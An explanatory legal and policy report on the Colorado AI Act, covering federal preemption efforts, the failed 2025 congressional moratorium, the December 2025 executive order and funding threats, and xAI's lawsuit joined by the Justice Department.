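# Federal pressure on the Colorado AI Act and its 2026 replacement

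## What Colorado's AI Act required and how federal law can override a state law

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) was a law on artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It was the first broad law of its kind in any US state, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024, with a start date of February 1, 2026, which legislators later moved to June 30, 2026. Polis signed a narrower law to replace it before that date, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported in May 2026.

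Between those two signatures, the federal government turned against the Act. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order that named Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the Act. Whether this pressure led to the repeal depends on what the Act would have required, how Colorado's own leaders felt about it from the start, and how much power the federal government has over a state law.

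### What companies would have had to do

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) centers on "consequential decisions", which materially affect whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of these. An AI system counted as high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. To be a substantial factor, the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it, so a score that a recruiter consults before choosing would probably have qualified. Spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters did not count as high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

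The Act split responsibility between developers, who make or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, who use a high-risk one. Both would have had to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This standard applied to a company's conduct, so a company could have met it even if its system discriminated. A company that met the Act's specific requirements, which were mostly paperwork, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

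Developers would have had to give their customers documentation on training data, known limitations, tests for discrimination, and how people should use and monitor the system. They would also have had to post a public summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer learned from its own testing or from a customer's credible report that a system had caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every known deployer.

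The heavier load fell on deployers, who would have needed:

- a risk management program, reasonable by the light of a recognized standard such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency
- an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification, setting out the system's purpose, data, performance, risks of discrimination and the steps against them
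- a notice to each person before the system played its part in a decision
- after an unfavorable decision, a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible
- a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination

Firms with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. The act treated insurers and banks already under comparable rules as compliant.

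Only the attorney general could have enforced the Act. A rejected applicant could not have sued under it but could still have brought claims under other laws. A violation would have been an unfair trade practice. Colorado's consumer protection statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each affected consumer or transaction. Companies would have had a defense if they found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

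### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

Much of the later fight concerns the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The term covered cases where relying on an AI system led to "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantaged a person or group because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because of the word "impact", the definition covers disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face produces a worse outcome for a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The Colorado Sun (2024) contrasted the act, which applied regardless of intent, with other laws that protect people from intentional discrimination. That contrast is slightly overstated, because federal employment law also lets applicants challenge neutral hiring rules that have an unequal effect.

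The word "unlawful" limits the whole phrase. On its plainest reading, the Act counted a gap between groups only if another state or federal law already prohibited it, so it created no new class of forbidden outcomes. Trump's executive order quotes the definition without "unlawful", judging by the passage in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Critics do have a reasonable point, though. The duty of care applied to foreseeable *risks*, so a company would have had to guess in advance which gaps a court would find unlawful, and a nervous one might have tried to remove every gap. The legislature had already narrowed the text somewhat. Under the bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), a system only had to materially increase the risk of unlawful treatment or impact.

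The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and use for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The opening pages of xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quote only the last six words and describe the exemption as permission for discrimination that Colorado favors. The full wording is narrower. It covers widening the pool, for example by showing a job advertisement to more women, and does not mention choosing among the people who apply. Still, xAI's objection has some basis, because legislators would have had little reason to include the exemption unless they thought that some efforts of this kind might otherwise count as discrimination.

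Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women in Colorado apply to a large employer, which has bought a résumé screener from a software company. The screener isn't given applicants' sex, but it awards points for an unbroken work history, and the women in this pool more often have gaps. It passes 300 men (30%) and 200 women (20%). This is a disparate impact, because a woman's chance of passing is two thirds of a man's.

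Under federal employment law, an employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If an unbroken work history really did matter for the job, the disparity might be legal, and then it would not have been algorithmic discrimination under Colorado's act either.

The Act would have required the software company to document how it tested for gaps like this one and to share its findings with the employer. The employer would have had to tell all 2,000 applicants about the screener beforehand, analyze the risk in its impact assessment, check the results every year, and give the 1,500 rejected applicants reasons and a way to appeal. The Act set no maximum gap and did not require the employer to pass men and women at equal rates. An employer that skipped the 2,000 notices could in theory have faced penalties of up to $40 million.

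### Doubts in Colorado before any federal move

The bill passed the House 41–22, with about half a dozen Democrats opposed, and the Senate 28–7, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis signed it with a statement criticizing parts of it. Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* has the longest extract, in which he worried about the law's effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules. He wrote that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was better left to the federal government, which could "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators." He also objected that the law regulated results regardless of intent, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect,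 The Hill reported.

Colorado Governor Polis was asking for federal preemption a year before Congress took up the moratorium. He wanted national protections to replace the state ones, rather than a ban on state laws with no federal protections in their place.

Four weeks later, in an open letter dated June 13 (State of Colorado, 2024), Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez promised to revise the Act before it took effect. Local businesses had told them that a broad definition of AI, together with duties to disclose in advance, could raise costs and make it harder to attract capital. The three officials proposed to limit the law to the most high-risk systems and to put the burden on developers rather than on small firms that only use AI within software they buy. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with ordinary investigations after the fact,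 and the consumer's right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general, and said they were open to delaying the Act.

Read literally, these changes would have removed most of the notices and reports the Act required. The promise to make them was signed by the governor, the law's Senate sponsor, and the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. They made it about eighteen months before Trump's executive order, and anyone who claims that federal pressure caused Colorado's retreat has to account for that.

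### How Washington can act against a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express and implied forms.

The simplest way for federal law to override state law is express preemption, in which Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating something. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives two examples. The statute that deregulated the airlines also barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act largely keeps states from setting emission rules for new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Congress could do the same for AI, and the 2025 moratorium was an attempt to do so.

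Courts can also infer preemption from a federal statute's structure and purpose, without such a clause. This implied preemption takes two forms. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. The other form arises when state and federal law conflict, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. Congress's purpose is decisive in every form of preemption. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to displace states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, but the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, according to the Congressional Research Service.

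The weak point of an implied preemption claim against Colorado's Act was that there was no federal AI statute for it to conflict with. Ropes & Gray expected the administration to argue that state AI laws obstruct federal objectives, but noted that, by the executive order's own terms, no national standard exists. The administration's main candidate for a federal law that could override state AI laws was Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. But states have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside Section 5, and courts have not traditionally treated it as displacing them.

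A lawsuit can challenge a state law directly under the Constitution, without relying on a federal statute. One possible ground is the First Amendment's protection of speech. Another common ground is the dormant Commerce Clause, a court-made rule that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not legislated. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court made this rule harder to use in a 2023 case about pork, when it held that such challenges generally fail unless the state purposely favors its own businesses over outsiders. Challengers therefore rely on a test from a 1970 case in which the Court struck down an Arizona requirement that growers pack their cantaloupes in the state. Under that test, a law is invalid if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.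 Bullock doubts that a federal judge would overrule a legislature's view of those benefits.

A company can raise a preemption or constitutional claim as a defense when the state enforces the law, or it can sue beforehand. The Eleventh Amendment generally shields states from private suits, so the company sues the responsible official, which is why xAI's complaint names Weiser as the defendant. The Justice Department can support a private case or bring its own. Ropes & Gray stressed that companies must keep obeying the state law until a court rules.

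Conditions on federal money, by contrast, leave the state law valid. The federal government tells a state that it will lose certain grants if it keeps or enforces the law, and the state chooses. This pressure can influence legislators before a court has ruled on whether the condition is legal, and there may never be a ruling. Bullock considered the funding threats the part of Trump's order most likely to affect state AI laws, especially in smaller, rural, conservative states that need the money.

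### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and directing it at a state does not make it a statute. The clearest precedent is the US Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that 51 Mexican nationals were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences because US authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. State rules limited repeat petitions, so Texas's highest criminal court refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who had been sentenced to death.

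The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It accepted that the president had compelling reasons, but held that presidential power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," and found no such source for an order that set aside Texas's rules. Ted Cruz, who later became a leading Senate supporter of the moratorium on state AI laws, argued the case for Texas. Colorado's then attorney general signed a brief supporting Texas.

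Bush could at least cite a treaty, but Congress had considered AI preemption twice in 2025 and enacted nothing. Failed bills are weak evidence of what Congress wants, and they do not authorize the president to act in its place. Trump's order directed agencies to look for ways to preempt state laws but, as Bullock noted, did not purport to preempt any itself. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress has given them. A president can tell an agency to use that power but cannot enlarge it. The order's litigation route was slower still. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would first have to identify a state law and refer it to the Justice Department, which would then have to sue and persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

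## The ten-year moratorium proposed in Congress and Colorado's 2025 delay

Congress came closest to overriding the Colorado AI Act in the spring of 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but the Senate removed it. In August, Colorado postponed its own law by five months. Colorado's legislature did not meet while the moratorium was before Congress, which is a reason to doubt that the proposal caused the delay.

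### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on May 11, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that the full House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium, one subsection of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enactment from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce."

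This wording covered the Colorado AI Act. The bill defined an automated decision system as a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making," which is close to a description of Colorado's high-risk systems. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the Act among the laws that states could no longer enforce under the moratorium.

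There were two exceptions. To qualify for the first, a law had to meet three conditions together:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures so as to speed its adoption
- it placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, documentation or civil liability, for example) unless federal law imposed it, or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI
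- any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems

Colorado's Act charged no fee, but it failed the other two conditions because its purpose was to protect consumers and it required documentation, assessments and notices only for AI systems. The second exception exempted provisions whose violation carries a criminal penalty, and the Act had only civil penalties.

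So neither exception would have exempted the Colorado AI Act from the moratorium. Colorado might have argued that it could still regulate a tool that an employer built for itself and never sold, since such a tool had arguably not "entered into interstate commerce." But that would have preserved only a small part of the Act's scope, and courts usually read "interstate commerce" broadly. The Act would have remained law, because the moratorium blocked enforcement rather than legislation, but the attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035.

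### Why the Senate tied it to broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, so they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator can object to a provision that is extraneous to the budget, and that waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A bare ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. The office of Colorado's Senator John Hickenlooper predicted in May that the Senate would remove the moratorium for this reason, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025).

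Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the problem with a June 5 text that made compliance with the moratorium a condition of money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. BEAD had $42.45 billion, and the bill would have added $500 million. According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), this link to federal spending helped the moratorium get a favorable opinion from the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules.

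This replaced the House's express preemption with a funding condition, so Colorado could have gone on enforcing its Act by giving up the money.

It was unclear how much money the condition covered. Cruz said that it applied only to the new $500 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, read the plain text as covering all $42.45 billion, though they acknowledged that a court might disagree. The parliamentarian reopened her review and, according to a release from Senate Democrats quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), accepted the provision only if it was limited to the $500 million. With that limit, only about 1% of the program was at risk. A state could have declined the new grants and kept its AI laws, which is roughly how Cruz presented the choice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business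 Leaders Voice Support* quoted him as saying "The issue is settled" and called the program optional.

Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading Republican critic of the moratorium, had agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten it. Their version would have lasted five years and allowed some state laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses, provided they did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, saying the wording did not protect the people who most needed it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

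The vote shows that by then almost nobody in the Senate would defend this provision, but the count is a poor measure of opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed, and several of the 99 later supported other attempts at preemption.

### The case for and against

Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that conflicting state rules would burden companies. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* emphasized that small companies would have to track hundreds of bills and work out how each state's law differed. It cited an estimate that a comparable California law would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year.

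That figure is weak evidence about Colorado's startups, because the California law targeted larger businesses and Colorado had already excused many small deployers from the most expensive duties. The patchwork of laws like Colorado's was also still mostly a prediction. A representative of the Colorado Technology Association, which backed the ten-year moratorium, complained in Denver7's *Colorado's artificial intelligence law faces uncertain future* that Colorado was still the only state with this level of AI regulation. If so, companies did not yet face a similarly demanding law that conflicted with Colorado's, though they could fairly worry about what other states would do next.

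Opponents objected that the moratorium would suspend laws without replacing them. I think this was the strongest objection, since companies that want one national rule are not asking for no rules. Forty attorneys general from states and territories raised it in a May 16 letter, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025). Phil Weiser led the letter with colleagues from Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont. In early June, 260 Republican state lawmakers, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a separate letter against the moratorium.

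Child safety divided Republicans. Cantwell's list showed that victims of sexually explicit deepfakes would lose the right to sue under some state laws, although criminal bans would remain in force. It also named Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from imitations of their voices, as a law the moratorium might block.

The states' rights objection was partly political and partly constitutional. Congress can override state law when it regulates private business, but the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. A ban on state AI rules, with no federal AI rules behind it, came close to doing that. But the House version might well have survived, because a court could have read it as granting companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, which is how the justices in *Murphy* understood the airline deregulation statute.

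### Polis for, Weiser against

Governor Jared Polis and Weiser disagreed about the moratorium. Polis's spokeswoman told KUNC that he supported "pre-empting state law for several years to give Congress time" to write a national standard, though his office would have preferred a period shorter than ten years. Weiser called a ten-year ban "a huge mistake."

But Weiser also criticized the Act. In his written testimony of May 5, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called it "a problematic law" and asked for a year's delay. He thought developers should be responsible for impact assessments, and warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. He also preferred national leadership to state action.

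Polis and Weiser differed mainly on sequence. Polis would have suspended state laws first and trusted Congress to fill the gap, while Weiser wanted the federal standard first. Late in 2025, after seeing a draft of Trump's executive order, Weiser accepted in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that a robust federal law should preempt state rules in most areas, so long as state attorneys general could enforce it.

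Among legislators, Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Act's main sponsors, called the moratorium "crazy" and defended states as laboratories of democracy.

### Whether the moratorium drove Colorado's delay

Colorado tried to amend the Act before the moratorium was proposed. Senate Bill 25-318 would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, cut some reporting duties, exempted small startups and postponed the Act to 2027, according to the Reason Foundation. It failed in the last days of the session, after a task force of business, labor and consumer groups had worked for months without reaching a compromise.

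On May 5 Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor, Senator Michael Bennet and two members of the US House asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027, as MLex's *Colorado AG, governor, Denver mayor, federal lawmakers urge delaying AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. Legislators adjourned without delaying it.

| 2025 | Congress | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | | Amending bill fails; joint letter asks for a delay |
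| May 7 | | Regular session ends |
| May 11 | House committee releases the moratorium | |
| May 22 | House passes it, 215–214 | |
| June 5 | Senate text ties it to broadband money | |
| July 1 | Senate removes it, 99–1 | |
| July 4 | Trump signs the package without it | |
| Late August | | Special session |
| August 28 | | Polis signs the delay to June 30, 2026 |

The amending bill's failure and the joint letter both came six days before the House committee released the moratorium's text, so the moratorium cannot explain either. In his testimony, Weiser did not mention a pending federal ban, and complained that Congress had shown an "inability to lead." No ban was pending when legislators returned in August, seven weeks after the Senate vote.

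The moratorium's defeat may have led indirectly to Colorado's delay. While the moratorium was pending, opponents of the Act had some hope that Congress would preempt it, and according to KUNC, business leaders wanted a special session if Congress did not. The defeat left the February 2026 start date in place, which may have made a delay more urgent.

The same federal package affected Colorado more clearly through the state's budget. Polis had said he would not recall legislators for the AI law alone but would include it if they had to return for other reasons. Federal funding cuts then gave him such a reason, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) reported in July. *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, by the law firm Taft, attributes the delay to compliance costs, industry lobbying and the effect on the state's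 finances. Polis estimated that the law would cost the state government up to $6 million a year.

Legislators again failed to agree on substantive changes to the AI Act. Senate Bill 25B-004, which Polis signed, only delayed the act's effective date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. It gave companies five more months instead of the eleven requested in the May letter.

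### Later bills and the 2026 elections

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Republicans were looking for another bill to carry the preemption. House leaders considered the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the final version did not preempt state AI laws. Trump signed his executive order that December.

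On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The framework was a set of recommendations with no legal force.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed a three-year ban on any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development meant what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and judging whether it is safe to release. The draft expressly preserved state laws on the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use"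 of AI products, as well as laws of general application.

A law about the use of AI would therefore have survived. If Colorado had not already repealed its 2024 Act by June, all of the Act's requirements for deployers would have survived, and probably also the requirement that developers give their customers certain documents. The developer's duty of reasonable care would have been at risk to the extent that it required a company to test a model for bias before release.

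The same two sponsors later introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill would not block state rules for deployers and users, and that much could depend on how broadly courts read "developer." On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stand. Such a floor would give Colorado no reason to weaken its law, which is close to the opposite of what the moratorium's supporters had wanted.

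Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from January Republicans can no longer pass preemption through reconciliation without Democratic votes. Democrats cannot easily impose their version either. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation. A federal statute now needs terms that both Trump and a Democratic Congress can accept, and Congress had not passed one by the start of December 2026.

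## The December 2025 executive order, the funding threat and the lawsuit

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate removed the moratorium, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complains that state AI laws form a patchwork, push "ideological bias" into models and reach beyond state borders. The only law he names is Colorado's Act, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

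### What Trump told each agency to do

| Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any to refer to the task force | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment" funds | March 11, 2026 |
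| All agencies | Assess whether they may put AI conditions on their own discretionary grants | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |

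Much of this depended on the Commerce list, which had to include at least laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. Commerce could hardly have omitted Colorado's Act, because Trump had already accused it of forcing models to alter truthful outputs and it required many disclosures.

It is unclear whether Commerce ever published the list. xAI sued four weeks after the deadline, and its complaint discussed the executive order and the White House's March legislative framework at length but cited no Commerce evaluation. A federal finding against the Act would have helped xAI, so the list probably did not exist by then. The task force did not need to wait for the list, because the order also let the Justice Department challenge laws that were not on it.

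Agencies were also to consider withholding discretionary grants from states whose AI laws conflicted with Trump's policy. Those laws included any that the task force had challenged, so a federal lawsuit could put a state's grants at risk before any judge had ruled. A state could keep the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce its law while the grant lasted.

### How much broadband money was exposed

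Non-deployment funds are the money left in a state's BEAD allocation after its approved building costs, and states hoped to spend them on other things. The order did not threaten the building grants.

The Commerce Department allotted Colorado about $826.5 million in broadband funds in 2023. By June 2026, about $20 billion of the $42.45 billion national program, or 47%, was on hold, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). If Colorado's building costs took up the average share of its allocation, it had roughly $390 million at stake, though its approved costs could make the actual figure much higher or lower. The national amount on hold was about forty times the $500 million that the Senate's final moratorium text had put at risk.

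There is no sign that Washington withheld money from Colorado in particular, and the hold applied nationwide. In September the Commerce Department's broadband agency opened some of the money to a new round of building bids and put off its decision on other uses (Neenan 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). Money spent in that round is arguably deployment money and so outside the AI condition. On September 30, states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California accepted its BEAD money in November but disputed the terms, and the state rules it insisted on enforcing concerned net neutrality and telephone service (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

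The condition would also have been vulnerable in court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress wrote no AI condition into BEAD, and the Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove one. Trump's lawyers seem to have seen the problem, because the order applied the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and told Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband networks. That case would have been hard to make against Colorado's Act, since a rule about résumé screeners has little to do with laying cable in rural counties.

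A threat can still work without a legal basis if legislators would rather not test it, and Colorado's legislators knew about this one. A Colorado General Assembly staff paper noted that the order singled out the state's law, and described a January 2026 webinar at which experts explained the order to state legislators. Weiser promised to challenge the order if the administration tried to withhold money over the Act. By September 2026 he had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*. Polis continued with the working group he had convened in October 2025, before the order, and in March 2026 it proposed dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

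The order did not stop other states from legislating. Six months later, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that they were passing more AI laws, though narrower ones, after governors had derailed broader bills as too hard on industry.

### Did the Act force "false results"?

The accusation of false results carried legal weight as well as political. If a state law made a model give false answers, it would arguably make the company deceive its customers, which Section 5 forbids, and this was the theory that Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to develop. It needs four premises:

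1. The model's output is true before anyone adjusts it.
2. That output leaves a protected group worse off.
3. The Act requires the company to remove the difference.
4. Removing the difference makes the output false.

The résumé screener passes 30% of men and 20% of women because it rewards an unbroken work history. Women fare worse, so the second premise holds. It is harder to say whether the output is true. "This applicant has a two-year gap" is a fact, and nothing in the Act required anyone to change it. But a pass or a fail is a recommendation based on a prediction that people without gaps will do the job better. The employer could check that prediction against the records of people it has hired. If those with gaps work just as well, the original scores were misleading, and dropping the points for unbroken histories would make the screener more accurate and narrow the difference in pass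 rates.

If gaps do predict poor work, the scores are accurate, but the difference is probably legal, and the Act's definition covered only "unlawful" differences. "Reasonable care" did not mean equal pass rates either. The third premise therefore fails in this case.

The harder cases are in between, where gaps predict performance slightly and a court might find that another test would serve the employer as well with less harm to women. The law could then make the employer give up a criterion that has some predictive value. But civil rights law has long required employers to ignore some facts, which is different from requiring them to assert something false. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles could not charge female employees more for their pensions, even though women live longer on average.

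Adding points to every woman's score would come closest to falsifying the output. Federal law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex since 1991, and the Act expressly left companies free to comply with federal law.

Trump's claim is more plausible as a prediction of how nervous companies would behave. Facing penalties of up to $20,000 per applicant and unsure which differences a court would excuse, an employer might pass 250 men and 250 women. Fifty men would then lose their places to women with lower scores, even if the scores were sound. Some companies might well have done this, but the Act did not require it, and its presumption in favor of companies that did the paperwork gave them an easier way to protect themselves.

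### xAI's case against the Act

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in Colorado's federal court on April 9, 2026, twelve weeks before the Act was due to take effect. It challenged only the duties on developers. It said that the Act covered its chatbot, Grok, because business customers use it in decisions about health care and finance. xAI forbids ordinary users to make high-stakes automated decisions with Grok, but has no such express ban in its terms for businesses.

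The company brought six claims on four grounds. Colorado has not yet had to answer any of them, but it had decent replies available.

**Free speech.** xAI argues that training a model is expression, much as the Supreme Court has treated a social network's choice of which posts to show, and that the duty of care would force it to retrain Grok to reflect Colorado's views on fairness. It also argues that the law depends on content, because a model that helps with hiring carries a duty that a model used for protein folding does not. The best reply is that the Act concerned what companies do to people with a system's output. The Supreme Court observed in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. This reply is stronger for a résumé screener than for a general chatbot,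 because retraining a chatbot might alter its answers to everybody. But the developer's duty covered only "intended and contracted uses", so xAI might have met it with contract terms or a separate configuration for hiring customers.

xAI's objection to the required disclosures is stronger. Courts are lenient about rules that make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts, but xAI says this leniency applies only to advertising, and that what counts as discrimination is anything but uncontroversial. It cites a 2025 ruling from the same court, in another case against Weiser, as support for the strictest review of a required statement about a product's risks. Colorado could answer that most of these documents were technical information for business customers, closer to a safety manual than to a political statement. The public summary and the reports of discrimination would have been harder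 to defend.

**Interstate commerce.** The Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gives the example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state, where staff use Grok in a medical decision, and argues that Colorado cannot regulate that transaction. It also argues that the cost of changing Grok nationwide far exceeds a speculative local benefit. The example is a good one, but it is a marginal case under the Act. xAI does business in Colorado and has many users there, and in its pork decision the Supreme Court reserved its doubts for laws that directly regulate outsiders with no connection to the state. A judge could block the Act's application to cases like the traveling patient's and leave the rest in force.

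xAI also argues that the benefit was small because existing federal and state laws "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. This undercuts its other claims. If discriminatory outcomes were already illegal, companies already had a reason to avoid them, and the Act did not impose a new theory of equality.

xAI argues that the law is too vague because it leaves unclear how far back "historical discrimination" goes, when a report of discrimination is "credible", and what "reasonable care" requires. Colorado had a good answer on "reasonable care", which is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and on "unlawful", which refers companies to decades of civil rights cases. Its answer was weaker on "historical discrimination" and "credible". Final rules from Weiser might have clarified those two terms, but he had not issued any when xAI sued.

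xAI says that the exemption for widening an applicant pool violated equal protection by giving racial preferences a safe harbor, contrary to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. But the exemption covered only widening the pool and did not dictate whom companies chose from it.

xAI also quoted Polis's and Weiser's own criticisms of the Act against them. These were embarrassing for Colorado, but a governor's view that a law is bad policy is not evidence that it is unconstitutional.

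### The Justice Department joins

The United States asked to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed the same day. Weiser did not oppose the request, and his office declined to comment, according to Reuters. The law firm Proskauer said the intervention appeared to be the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the executive order.

The Department's complaint rests exclusively on equal protection, as another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, noted. It does not argue preemption, although Trump had listed that among the task force's possible grounds. The obvious explanation is that there was no federal AI law to preempt Colorado's. Another is procedural, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the government joined the case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it an unconditional right to join equal protection cases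 that the attorney general certifies as important. The choice therefore doesn't prove that the Department had given up on preemption, but its first case against a state AI law did not test that argument.

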